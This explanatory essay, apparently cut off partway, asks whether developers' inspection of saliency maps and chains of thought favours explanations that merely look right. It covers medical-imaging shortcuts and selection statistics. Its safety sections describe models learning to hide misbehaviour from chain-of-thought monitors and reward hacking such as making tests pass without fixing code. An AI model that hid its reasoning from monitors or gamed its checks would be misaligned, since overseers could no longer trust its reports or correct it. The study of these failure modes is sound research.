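# Does human inspection of explanations during development select for explanations that merely look right?

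## What developers look at, and where selection can enter

A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, therefore build methods that produce explanations, meaning anything shown to a person as an account of why a model did what it did.

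For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Where organisations already used explanations, the most common readers were engineers debugging models they had trained, although the public case for explanations usually concerns patients, borrowers and other people affected by a model's decisions. Such an engineer reads an explanation, changes the model or the analysis, and reads again until the explanation makes sense. The question is whether this cycle, the inspection loop, favours explanations that merely look right.

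### A loop with chest X-rays

Suppose a team trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, and it scores well on test images. The team then runs a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that a method scores as important to the output. The map highlights a small metal marker in the corner of the film, which technicians at one of the hospitals use to tell left from right. That hospital has far more pneumonia patients, so its marker is a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. The team crops every image to the lungs and retrains the network. The new map highlights the lung, and the team moves on.

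The team is invented, but real models have had the same problems. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled cases by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also trained a network to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites, and its heat maps highlighted the metal marker.

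On a hopeful reading, the second map shows that the network has learned to look for cloudy lung tissue. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) made much the same repair to COVID-19 classifiers. Maps from the full films concentrated in the upper corners, where X-ray machines print text. Once the group blacked out everything outside the lungs, the maps took on the shape of the lungs, but there was hardly anything else left to highlight. The group also trained separate networks to identify the database each film came from. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.93 on full films to 0.78 on lungs alone, and one database was still recognisable at 0.91. The lung images therefore still contained a good deal of information about their origin. The experiment leaves open whether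 the disease classifiers used it, and since most images of a given diagnosis came from one database, identifying the source partly amounts to identifying the disease.

Zech and colleagues give a reason to expect such leftovers. They divided each film into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough on its own to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and compression can all leave traces across a whole picture. A bright patch on the lung could therefore mean that the network has detected either pneumonia or one hospital's scanner, because the map shows where the network picked something up but not what it was. The map may also misrepresent the network, which researchers have tested directly.

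### Four kinds of explanation

Developers produce saliency maps by applying a procedure to a trained model. Grad-CAM, a common choice for images, calculates how strongly the score for one answer responds to each cell of a coarse grid late in the network, then stretches the grid over the image. LIME and SHAP cover up patches of the input, record how the output changes, and give each patch a score for its contribution. The developer sees a heat map over the image, or coloured words when the input is text. Importance scores like these were the most widely used explanations that Bhatt and colleagues found.

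A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, builds its representation of each word or image patch by mixing in information from the others, in proportions it computes for each input. An attention map displays those proportions, often as a grid or as lines of varying thickness between words, so it needs no separate scoring procedure. A large model produces many such maps, so the developer also chooses which ones to look at.

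A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model generates it in the same way as the answer, one piece of a word at a time, and the developer reads ordinary prose, such as "John had five apples, he gave away two, so three remain." In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute the fluency of this text to the huge amount of human writing in the training data and to later training on people's ratings of responses.

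Feature labels describe a network's internals. To make one, a researcher picks a single unit, or a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and collects the inputs that activate it most strongly. A person or another language model then writes a phrase that seems to cover those inputs, such as "legal contracts". The developer sees the phrase, usually beside a few of the inputs.

### Faithful and plausible

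The terms for judging all four come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared two versions of a linear model trained to recognise handwritten digits. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the list of products is an exact explanation of the score. In the ordinary version, the pixel that contributed most always lay inside a box around the digit, so the explanation was both faithful and plausible. For the second version, they raised the weight on the top left pixel by the same amount for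 all ten digits. This raises all ten scores equally, so the model gives the same answers as before, with the same accuracy of 79.51%. But the top left pixel now always contributes most, so the exact explanation is still faithful but no longer plausible.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes COVID-19 classifiers whose saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers on X-rays. A pixel that raises every score equally doesn't affect the decision, but these markers did. When the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative films, the predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps looked wrong because the classifiers were wrongly relying on the markers.

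Agarwal and colleagues give an example of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A language model must decide whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in makes sense. With the two answer options in one order, the model accepts the sentence and explains that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it rejects the sentence and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take the throws. Either explanation would seem plausible on a quick reading, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

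The remaining combination, unfaithful and implausible, appears in a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. Their imaginary system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. All of the highlights are unfaithful, and the ones on punctuation are also implausible. Yet people who work with this system do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. Usefulness is thus distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility, and Sun (2026) treats it as a separate dimension in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

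Even a faithful explanation can mislead if its reader misinterprets it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which one part selects words and the other predicts from those words alone. Researchers consider the selected words faithful by construction. But a separate network given only the positions of the selected words correctly predicted one such classifier's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The selecting part may have encoded its verdict in the positions it chose, although the result shows only that the positions carried the information. A saliency map that highlights the lung can mislead in the same way if the network is using scanner texture there.

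### Why looking measures only plausibility

A developer can compare an explanation with her own idea of how the task should be done, but not with the model's actual workings. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood those workings would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. The same standard applies to attention maps and other explanations reputed to be transparent by design, because their transparency is a claim that someone has to check.

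A developer's idea of the task can mislead her about how the model works. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on full chest X-rays and then tested them on altered ones. For all five conditions, including pneumonia, the networks did better on X-rays with the lungs blanked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs. A faithful explanation of such a network would have to look strange to someone who expects a pneumonia detector to need the lungs.

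A sensible-looking saliency map also doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored maps by how tightly they concentrated on the chest, as a computed proxy for a reader's impression. They tested whether this score could separate a network's correct alarms from its false ones. For a convolutional network, the score did no better than chance at the training hospital (0.484, where 0.5 is chance) or at Stanford (0.487), but did somewhat better at two hospitals in Hanoi (0.618).

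Inspecting explanations is still useful. A glance at a map drew attention to the markers in the COVID-19 films. An implausible explanation is a sign of a problem in the model or in the explanation, and a developer can then find out which by swapping the marker and watching the output. But an explanation that looks fine gives her no reason to run that experiment.

Nevertheless, the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit ground truth for explanations, and many defined success as narrowing the gap between an explanation and the expert's intuition. The interviews predate today's language models, and they recorded what organisations were aiming for without measuring what happened to the models.

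### Where selection can act

Inspection creates selection pressure to the degree that it favours candidates that score well on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Here the measure is whether an explanation looks right, and the pressure can act in three places.

Selection can also act on the model's weights. A developer who dislikes a map can change the training data, or add a reward or a penalty, and train again. Zech and colleagues show how much the data alone can matter. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied the pneumonia rate at each. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, the network reached an AUC of 0.899 on new films from the same two hospitals but only 0.641 at a third. When both rates were 5%, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732, because recognising the hospital no longer helped the network predict pneumonia. The imaginary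 X-ray team could have balanced its data instead of cropping its images, and either change might have produced the same reassuring map. Nobody consulted an explanation in that experiment, so it tests only how training data affects what a network learns.

Selection can also enter when developers choose among trained models. Training on the same data with a different architecture, or just a different random starting point, produces a different network with different maps. Teixeira and colleagues trained three architectures on full films, and for two of them the maps for two of the three diagnoses missed the lungs almost completely. A developer who kept the third because of its maps would be selecting on appearance, even without adjusting any weights. Some argue that discarding a model because of its maps does much less harm than training one to produce maps that pass inspection. Pressure for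 high test scores may also work against selection for good-looking maps. The full-film networks had worse maps but better test scores, with a best F1 for COVID-19 of 0.94, compared with 0.83 after cropping.

Finally, the developer can leave the model unchanged and select the explanation, by choosing the method, its settings, or the examples to show. Methods often contradict one another, which gives the developer different explanations to choose from. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which 25 data scientists, engineers and researchers compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction by a network that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Asked which they would rely on and why, they cited a better fit with intuition in 32% of cases, about as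 often as the theory or recency of the method (33%). One participant rejected an explanation because it seemed unlikely that every feature had contributed to the prediction. The study recorded single choices rather than repeated rounds, but an inspection loop repeats the same kind of choice. Developers can also select which examples to show. Teixeira and colleagues warn that papers often show maps for a couple of handpicked images, and they averaged over their whole test set to avoid this.

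### What a "yes" would have to mean

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers who inspect explanations during development are measuring plausibility and using it as a proxy for faithfulness.

An explanation may look better at the end of the loop because the network itself has improved. If the team has stopped the network from relying on hospital markers, the map should look better, and it may be just as faithful as the ugly one it replaced. Inspection selects for explanations that merely look right only if it causes their appearance to improve more than their faithfulness.

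The comparison makes sense only if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, and if someone can measure it without asking whether the explanation is convincing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much better an observer predicts what a model will do on a slightly different input after seeing the model's answer and explanation, rather than the answer alone. By that measure, language models' explanations of themselves do carry information, so their faithfulness need not start at zero. If the development loop selected for explanations that merely look right, developers would become more and more convinced by the explanations, while their predictions of the model would improve less or not at all.

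Showing that inspection is the cause also requires a comparison, for instance with a second team that makes as many changes to the same model but never sees an explanation. No known study has run that comparison from the first inspection to the finished model, and the existing evidence covers individual steps of the process separately.

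## The view that repeated inspection optimises for appearance

The most pessimistic answer comes largely from writers who worry about AI systems far more capable than today's. Their argument starts with developers who build a test into training itself, a more forceful practice than inspection. Some of them then extend the argument to developers who only inspect explanations.

### Training against a detector

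Suppose developers have a tool that flags signs of cheating in a model's chain of thought, and they train the model by lowering its reward whenever the tool raises a flag. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such training favours partly "more aligned thoughts" and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". It favours both because both reduce the number of flags, and the reward depends only on the flags.

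Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the proportions, but he gives a reason to take the second part seriously when the detector is a person. Human raters make systematic errors, which don't cancel out over many ratings as random errors tend to. If the people reading chest X-ray maps always approve of a highlight on the lung, a process driven by their approval will favour highlights on the lung, whatever caused them.

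In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. Developers rely on such techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he expects training on them to make them useless for that purpose.

Commenting on an OpenAI experiment with written reasoning, he describes an order in which training finds its solutions. At first the model cheats and the monitor flags it. Under a little pressure, training finds the easy way to avoid flags, which is not to cheat. Cheating in a way the monitor misses scores better but is harder to reach, so training finds it only under much more pressure. If this order holds generally, a developer who looks at a few dozen saliency maps may never apply enough pressure to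 move training past the honest solution. Mowshowitz takes the stricter view that the pressure accumulates, so every use of the monitor's findings brings the model closer to hiding its reasoning.

### Faults that nobody can see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) grants that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields, but argues that it stops working when the fixes make problems harder to see.

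Wentworth's example is a software executive who worries about the error messages on her dashboard. She pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the messages and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers respond by writing software that fails silently. Customers have the same trouble as before, but the dashboard looks better, and over time the product probably gets worse because nobody notices new problems. Wentworth thinks that training language models on people's ratings of their answers works the same way, so he objects even to training on outputs, which Mowshowitz allows. His general case is an organisation that sees problems in its AI and trains until it no longer sees any, without addressing the root causes.

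This selection effect requires neither dishonesty nor a clever model. Wentworth writes that organisations come to hide problems even when no employee is consciously trying to, because "selection pressure suffices". Even in a weak model, ratings will favour the kinds of problem that people systematically overlook.

The executive's bonus does more harm than an ordinary failure to notice faults, because it turns visible faults into invisible ones. By contrast, a team that fixes every fault it can see still has its invisible faults, but no more of them than before, and its model has improved. Cropping X-rays to the lungs could remove a fault or hide it, depending on whether the network then relies on signs of disease or on traces of the hospital's scanner.

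Inspection can also fail because the developer doesn't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting a design that works, but not thinking to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing the generator would not prompt him to ask. Similarly, a developer who has never considered that a model might use image compression as a cue would not know to look for it in a saliency map.

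### From training to looking

Developers who inspect explanations don't usually put their opinion of them into the reward, so the argument needs a further step. Mowshowitz quotes a parable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts a model's chain of thought in a box to protect it. The box stops training from adjusting the weights to make the reasoning look better. Frog says there will now be no optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure."

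Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had already described how this could happen in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They examine when a main system would exploit weaknesses in the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. If developers use a helper only for evaluation, the main system has no direct incentive to fool it. The researchers still expect some pressure to fool the helper to "leak in", for example when developers use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change the run's settings.

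Proponents of this view compare repeated inspection to overfitting a test set. Researchers who never train on the test images can still try a hundred versions of a model, check each against those images and publish the best. Part of that model's score will come from quirks of the test. A developer does something similar when she abandons a run because its maps look wrong and keeps one whose maps look right.

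The FAR.AI researchers call this one of the less concerning cases. In a table of subjective ratings, they put the risk of exploitation at low to medium for auditing tools and high for training on a learned model of human preferences. Their remark therefore supports the claim that a leak exists, but not that it is large.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two more ways that inspection could shape a model's reasoning. Developers sometimes read the reasoning, discover that the model has been exploiting a flaw in a training task, and repair the task. Over several training runs this might put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning, because the repairs remove the flaws that models exploit openly and leave the ones they exploit without mentioning it. Human raters who see the reasoning along with the answer may also let it influence their preferences, and developers may then build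 those preferences into a reward that is supposed to score only answers.

Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, raised a similar concern in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026). The essay criticises the AI company Anthropic for accidentally exposing its models' chains of thought to the process that rewarded the models. It also discusses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as making software tests pass without repairing the software. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe might leave the tendency intact and push the model towards forms they are less likely to notice. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

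The argument can be extended to research itself, which can be seen as a selection process like a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm generates variants of a design, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats. A participant in one online discussion of interpretability made this comparison and feared that machine learning research might end up producing clear-seeming models and pretty visualisations while researchers missed what else was going on inside the models. The reply was that researchers can judge a technique by whether it lets them do something new, which is very different from training a system towards a flawed goal. This reply works only where researchers apply that test instead of judging a technique by how clear its pictures are.

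### An older worry about explanations

Researchers in explainable AI had described much the same process years earlier. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. Persuasion in this sense can be innocent, since a researcher might approximate a model with a decision tree forty levels deep and then cut it to ten so that people can follow it.

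Herman worries that researchers will lose track of how much accuracy they have given up. If they rank explanation methods by how well people respond to them, methods that match readers' expectations will score well. Journals then publish the top scorers, and other researchers imitate them without knowing which quality raised their scores. Where readers misunderstand the task, the ranking can eventually reward methods for agreeing with that misunderstanding.

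One of Herman's remedies is to write the pull of the reader's expectations into the procedure that fits the explanation, as an added penalty:

C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

The sum runs over the inputs, and C, a number between 0 and 1, measures how firmly the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. At C = 0 the penalty is zero and the explanation only has to fit the model. As C rises, the explanation moves towards what the user already believed. A developer who keeps adjusting an explanation until it makes sense to her may be adding the same penalty without knowing the value of C. Herman's position paper reports no experiment.

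A year earlier, Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, "deliberately or not", optimise for misleading but plausible ones. He discusses a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second puts the strategy into words. Its designers trained the second model to reproduce explanations from human players, so it could produce convincing accounts that had little to do with the first model's decisions. Lipton compares such accounts to those of college admissions officials, who may credit an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" for a decision that really reflects racial or gender discrimination.

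Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example of this, using a text classifier in which one part selects words and a second part predicts from them. Developers have trained the first part to select the words that people would give as reasons. A reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. The first part has learned that "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". But people avoid giving a country as their reason, so the first part bases a negative verdict on "Iran" and sends the second part the word "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, yet someone reading the explanation would think that the classifier had made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed".

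Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases like this that plausibility is best understood as a goal of whoever gives the explanation. The person receiving it wants to understand the decision, and being persuaded doesn't help with that, especially when the decision is wrong. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. However, their example involves training on human reasons, which is a much more direct pressure than a developer occasionally looking at explanations.

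### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers' concerns yield an argument about the inspection loop:

1. A developer can't see directly whether an explanation is faithful, so she decides what to keep and what to change by how it looks.
2. There are cheap ways to make an explanation look right without making it faithful. (Empirical.)
3. The changes she makes can reach them. (Empirical.)
4. Nothing else in the development process catches the result. (Empirical.)
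5. Over many rounds, therefore, explanations gain more in plausibility than in faithfulness.

Much depends on the empirical premises, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the X-ray team has 40 possible changes to try. Four would stop the network from relying on the hospital and so clean up the map. Twelve would clean up the map without stopping that reliance, and the other 24 would leave the map as ugly as before. If the team tries changes at random, starting afresh each time, and stops when the map looks right, it has a one in four chance (4 out of 16) of having fixed the problem, compared with one in ten if it picked a change without looking at the map. Inspection improves the team's odds, but the map will also look right in the three out of four cases where the problem remains.

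With one cosmetic change on the list instead of twelve, the chance of a real fix would be four in five. The second premise is therefore about the relative numbers of cosmetic changes and real fixes, and the existence of a cosmetic change isn't enough to establish it. People do seem fairly easy to convince. In the studies for *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. But an explanation of an incorrect prediction can be faithful, so this figure doesn't measure how often people approve of unfaithful explanations.

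The third premise depends on whether the developer changes the picture or the network. Switching to another explanation method can improve the picture directly, whereas retraining the network may or may not lead to a cosmetic solution. Critics have focused on this premise. Matt MacDermott, for example, argues that validating a model against a detector is very different from training against one.

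A check on the fourth premise would be a test the team hasn't used to choose its changes, such as X-rays from a third hospital. Suppose this test rejects ten of the twelve cosmetic changes and none of the real fixes. A change that passes both tests then has a two in three chance of being real, up from one in four. The team would gradually lose this protection if it kept reusing the same X-rays, for the reason the FAR.AI researchers give about test sets.

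Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet civilisation has survived. He replies that people do hide problems, that disasters often reveal them, and that the disasters so far have been too small to wipe out humanity. This implies that something outside the loop would eventually check a pneumonia detector's results, though patients may be harmed in the process.

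*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites a broader objection from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all model training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals, and thinks the right choice depends on empirical facts that nobody knows yet. The essay accepts that training on such stand-ins partly favours hidden misbehaviour, but still recommends using some of them in training and reserving others for evaluation. Under that plan, developers could still act on some of what they see, as long as the reserved tests did not influence their choices.

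## The view that rejecting poor candidates differs from training against a test

Critics of the pessimistic view distinguish two ways a developer can use a test. She can reject a candidate that fails and draw a new one, or she can train against the test, changing the model's weights until it passes. MacDermott argued in 2025, with a short calculation, that rejection is much safer than training against the test.

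### Two uses of the same test

MacDermott imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an AI system. Only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned system, roughly one that pursues what its developers intended. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The arithmetic is the same for any hidden property, such as whether a pneumonia detector relies on signs of disease, so we can simply call candidates sound or faulty.

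Suppose the developers save the test for the end of training, discard every candidate that fails, and stop at the first that passes. Out of 100 candidates, 10 are sound, and 9 of those pass. Another 9 passes come from the 90 faulty candidates. Half of the candidates that pass are therefore sound, so rejection raises the developers' chance of ending up with a sound one from 10% to 50%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

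odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound candidates ÷ pass rate of faulty candidates)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, which gives even odds.

Now suppose the developers train against the test by penalising failure during training. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, in that every faulty candidate that fails has a version with slightly different weights that is just as faulty but passes. Training changes the weights a little at a time and will probably reach that version. Detectable faults then become undetectable ones, and the share of sound candidates stays at about 10%. He admits that this figure is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the set-up.

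He also imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first one who can translate it does speak French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster, so the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it and collects the money.

A developer is in Alice's position if she throws away a pneumonia detector because its saliency map highlights the metal marker, then trains another without using what the map showed her. Toad was right that this still applies selection pressure, but here the pressure favours sound detectors.

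### Rare successes and shared failures

The 50% figure depends on the numbers chosen, as MacDermott accepts. If only 1% of candidates are sound, and sound ones are only twice as likely to pass as faulty ones, about 2% of the candidates that pass will be sound. Adding tests helps if their errors are independent. With his original numbers, a candidate that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being sound. But two colleagues looking at the same saliency map probably share the same expectations about lungs, so their approval is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

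Another objection is that the candidates may tend to be sound or unsound together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them are sound and a 90% chance that none is. A candidate that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being sound. One that passes after a single failure has only a 10% chance, because the failure was evidence that none of the candidates is sound. After two failures the chance is about 1%. Developers who keep testing candidates will always get a pass eventually, and overall that pass will come from a sound candidate 10% of the time, which is no better than training against the test.

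MacDermott agreed that rejection helps only where some ideas work and others don't, though he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy. The objection matters for debugging because a developer's candidates often have a lot in common. If she retrains a network on the same films from the same two hospitals, changing only the random starting point, training rewards the new network for recognising the hospital just as it did the old one, so she should be suspicious if she gets a clean map after ten bad ones.

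A longer reply to MacDermott disputes his general lesson. Training against a test changes both terms on the right of Bayes' rule. It usually makes the test less informative, but it may also produce more sound candidates. If training raised the share of sound candidates from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than with rejection even if every candidate then passed. The reply suggests that such a gain is most likely early in training, before a model can fake a pass. It adds that training won't necessarily lead to a faulty neighbour just because that neighbour passes. If the rest of the training objective strongly favours the failing version, a small penalty for failing may change very little.

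Rejection also requires more training. In MacDermott's example only 18% of candidates pass, so developers train between five and six on average to get one that does. That is feasible for a small X-ray classifier but too expensive for the largest language models. The reply therefore recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to find bad training ideas, and then dropping them. A developer who is debugging hopes to do something similar.

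### What a debugging developer does

Rejection in MacDermott's sense requires the developer to ignore what was wrong with the last candidate, while debugging means finding out what was wrong and changing it. When the imaginary X-ray team cropped its images because the map had highlighted the marker, it was doing repair, which means changing a failed candidate until it passes. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation is not pure rejection, since developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score, not just a passing one. He thinks it still involves a good deal of trying things at random.

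His example can be extended to cover repair. Of the 100 candidates, 82 fail the test, 81 of them faulty and 1 sound. Suppose the team repairs all 82 until they pass, and that a share c of the 81 faulty ones are truly cured while the rest merely learn to pass. If the sound candidate survives its repair, the share of sound candidates is then:

(10 + 81c) ÷ 100

| Share of failed faulty candidates truly cured (c) | Sound share of all 100 | Sound share of the 82 repaired |
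|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1/4 | 30% | 26% |
| 1/3 | 37% | 34% |
| 0.49 | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 64% | 67% |

If none of the cures are real, repair does no better than training against an easily circumvented test. Repair matches rejection when about half of the cures are real, and does better when more of them are. In the earlier illustration with 4 real fixes and 12 cosmetic ones, a team choosing among them at random would have c = 1/4. Repair would then raise the share of sound candidates from 10% to 30%, while rejection would raise it to 50%.

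An automatic training procedure makes whatever change reduces the penalty, but a developer has the advantage of being able to choose a change because she understands the fault, as she would if she balanced the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. Understanding part of a fault may not be enough, though, since the lungs in a cropped X-ray still carry traces of the hospital it came from. The value of c probably varies from fault to fault, and researchers have begun to measure it by correcting networks' maps and then testing the networks.

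Repair also makes all 100 candidates pass, so a pass no longer distinguishes sound candidates from faulty ones, and the team needs another test that it has saved for the end. It can keep some of the information by recording which candidates passed before any repair. Each of those 18 has even odds of being sound, whereas a repaired candidate has odds of about 1 to 2 at c = 1/3.

Repair does leave more sound candidates in total, 37 at c = 1/3 compared with the 9 that rejection keeps. That would matter to a team that wanted many models and had another way to tell which were sound. A hospital that needs one pneumonia detector cares more about the chance that its detector is sound.

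### Choosing the best-looking of twenty

Developers may compare several explanations, or several models with their explanations, and keep the one that looks best rather than apply a pass mark. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what this achieves in a simple case, where appearance is the sum of faithfulness and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The winner's gain in appearance then divides between faithfulness and error in proportion to their variances.

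If faithfulness and error both have a standard deviation of 1, appearance has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking explanation exceeds the average appearance by about 2.6. Half of that is faithfulness and half is error, or about 1.3 each. The developer has picked an explanation that is considerably more faithful than average, but its advantage appears twice as large as it is.

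If the error has a standard deviation of 3, faithfulness accounts for only a tenth of the variance in appearance. The winner's appearance is about 5.9 above average, of which about 0.6 comes from faithfulness and 5.3 from error. In both cases appearance improves more than faithfulness, so inspection does favour explanations that look better than they are. The developer would still have done worse, on average, by choosing at random. The harm comes if she assumes the winner is as faithful as it looks.

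The number of candidates limits how much selection of this kind can do. Picking one out of 20 involves at most 4.3 bits of choice, because 2^4.3 is about 20. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the number of bits matters. Suppose that any analysis chosen in advance has a probability β of misleading the analyst. If she instead chooses her analysis based on earlier results that can be described in k bits, she could have seen at most 2^k different results, so the probability of being misled is at most 2^k × β. For a choice among 20 candidates, that limit is 20β.

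A developer who stops at the first acceptable map is in much the same position, because only the number of maps she rejected can vary. If she records a yes or no in each of twenty rounds, and each answer affects what she tries next, there are about a million possible histories and the guarantee becomes almost useless. She also sees a whole picture each time, which can convey far more than a yes or no. The bound is a worst case, so she may not be misled even when there are many possible histories, but counting bits can no longer rule out that she is.

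### When selection backfires

Selection can also worsen what developers care about, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared it with training. They used reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. One large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones were trained to imitate it. The researchers then either generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, or trained the language model on the small model's scores. Under both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For a given score from the small model, the two methods gave fairly similar results, although training reached a higher peak.

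This complicates MacDermott's distinction, because choosing the best of many candidates does not change any weights. Gao and colleagues fitted the large model's score after selection with the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for each small model and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from their starting point. The loss, βd², grows faster than the gain, αd, and eventually exceeds it. But they selected from up to 60,000 candidates, which gives a d of about 3.2, compared with 1.4 for 20 candidates. MacDermott's developers also accept any candidate that passes, whereas Gao and colleagues always chose the candidate with the highest score, which is where a flawed score is most likely to be wrong.

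The bell-curve calculation predicts no fall in true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a theorem that, if large errors are sufficiently rare and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises true value without limit. A fall must therefore come from a different kind of error. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how several kinds of error affect the result when developers keep the highest-scoring of a growing number of candidates. With bell-curve errors, the winner's true value keeps rising. With errors that are occasionally enormous, it rises and then falls back to the average, because the top score eventually goes to whichever candidate had the largest error in its favor. If the errors are largest among poor candidates, the winner can be worse than a random pick, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

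Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in existing data, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task with 32 answers to each question. In only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. For three of the reward models, picking the top-scoring program out of 32 did 8 to 17 percentage points worse than picking one at random.

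No known study has established which pattern people's judgements of explanations follow. Their errors could plausibly be larger for poor candidates, because an unfaithful explanation can look exactly as the developer expects, while a faithful one has to reflect what the network does.

Dropping the assumption of independence can have a similar effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses measures whose errors depend on the goal, including a case in which raising the measure drives the expected goal down towards zero. The twenty explanations give a simpler example. If the error's standard deviation stays at 3 but less faithful explanations tend to have more flattering errors, with a correlation of −0.5, the best-looking of the 20 is about 0.35 less faithful than average. So whether inspection helps or harms depends on the kind of mistakes people make as well as how many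 candidates they look at.

### What happened to reused test sets

Writers who expect inspection to go wrong compare it to overfitting a test set. Computer scientists had good theoretical reasons to worry about such overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that statistical theory assumes analysts fix their hypotheses before they see the data, but in practice they explore the data and choose each new analysis based on earlier results.

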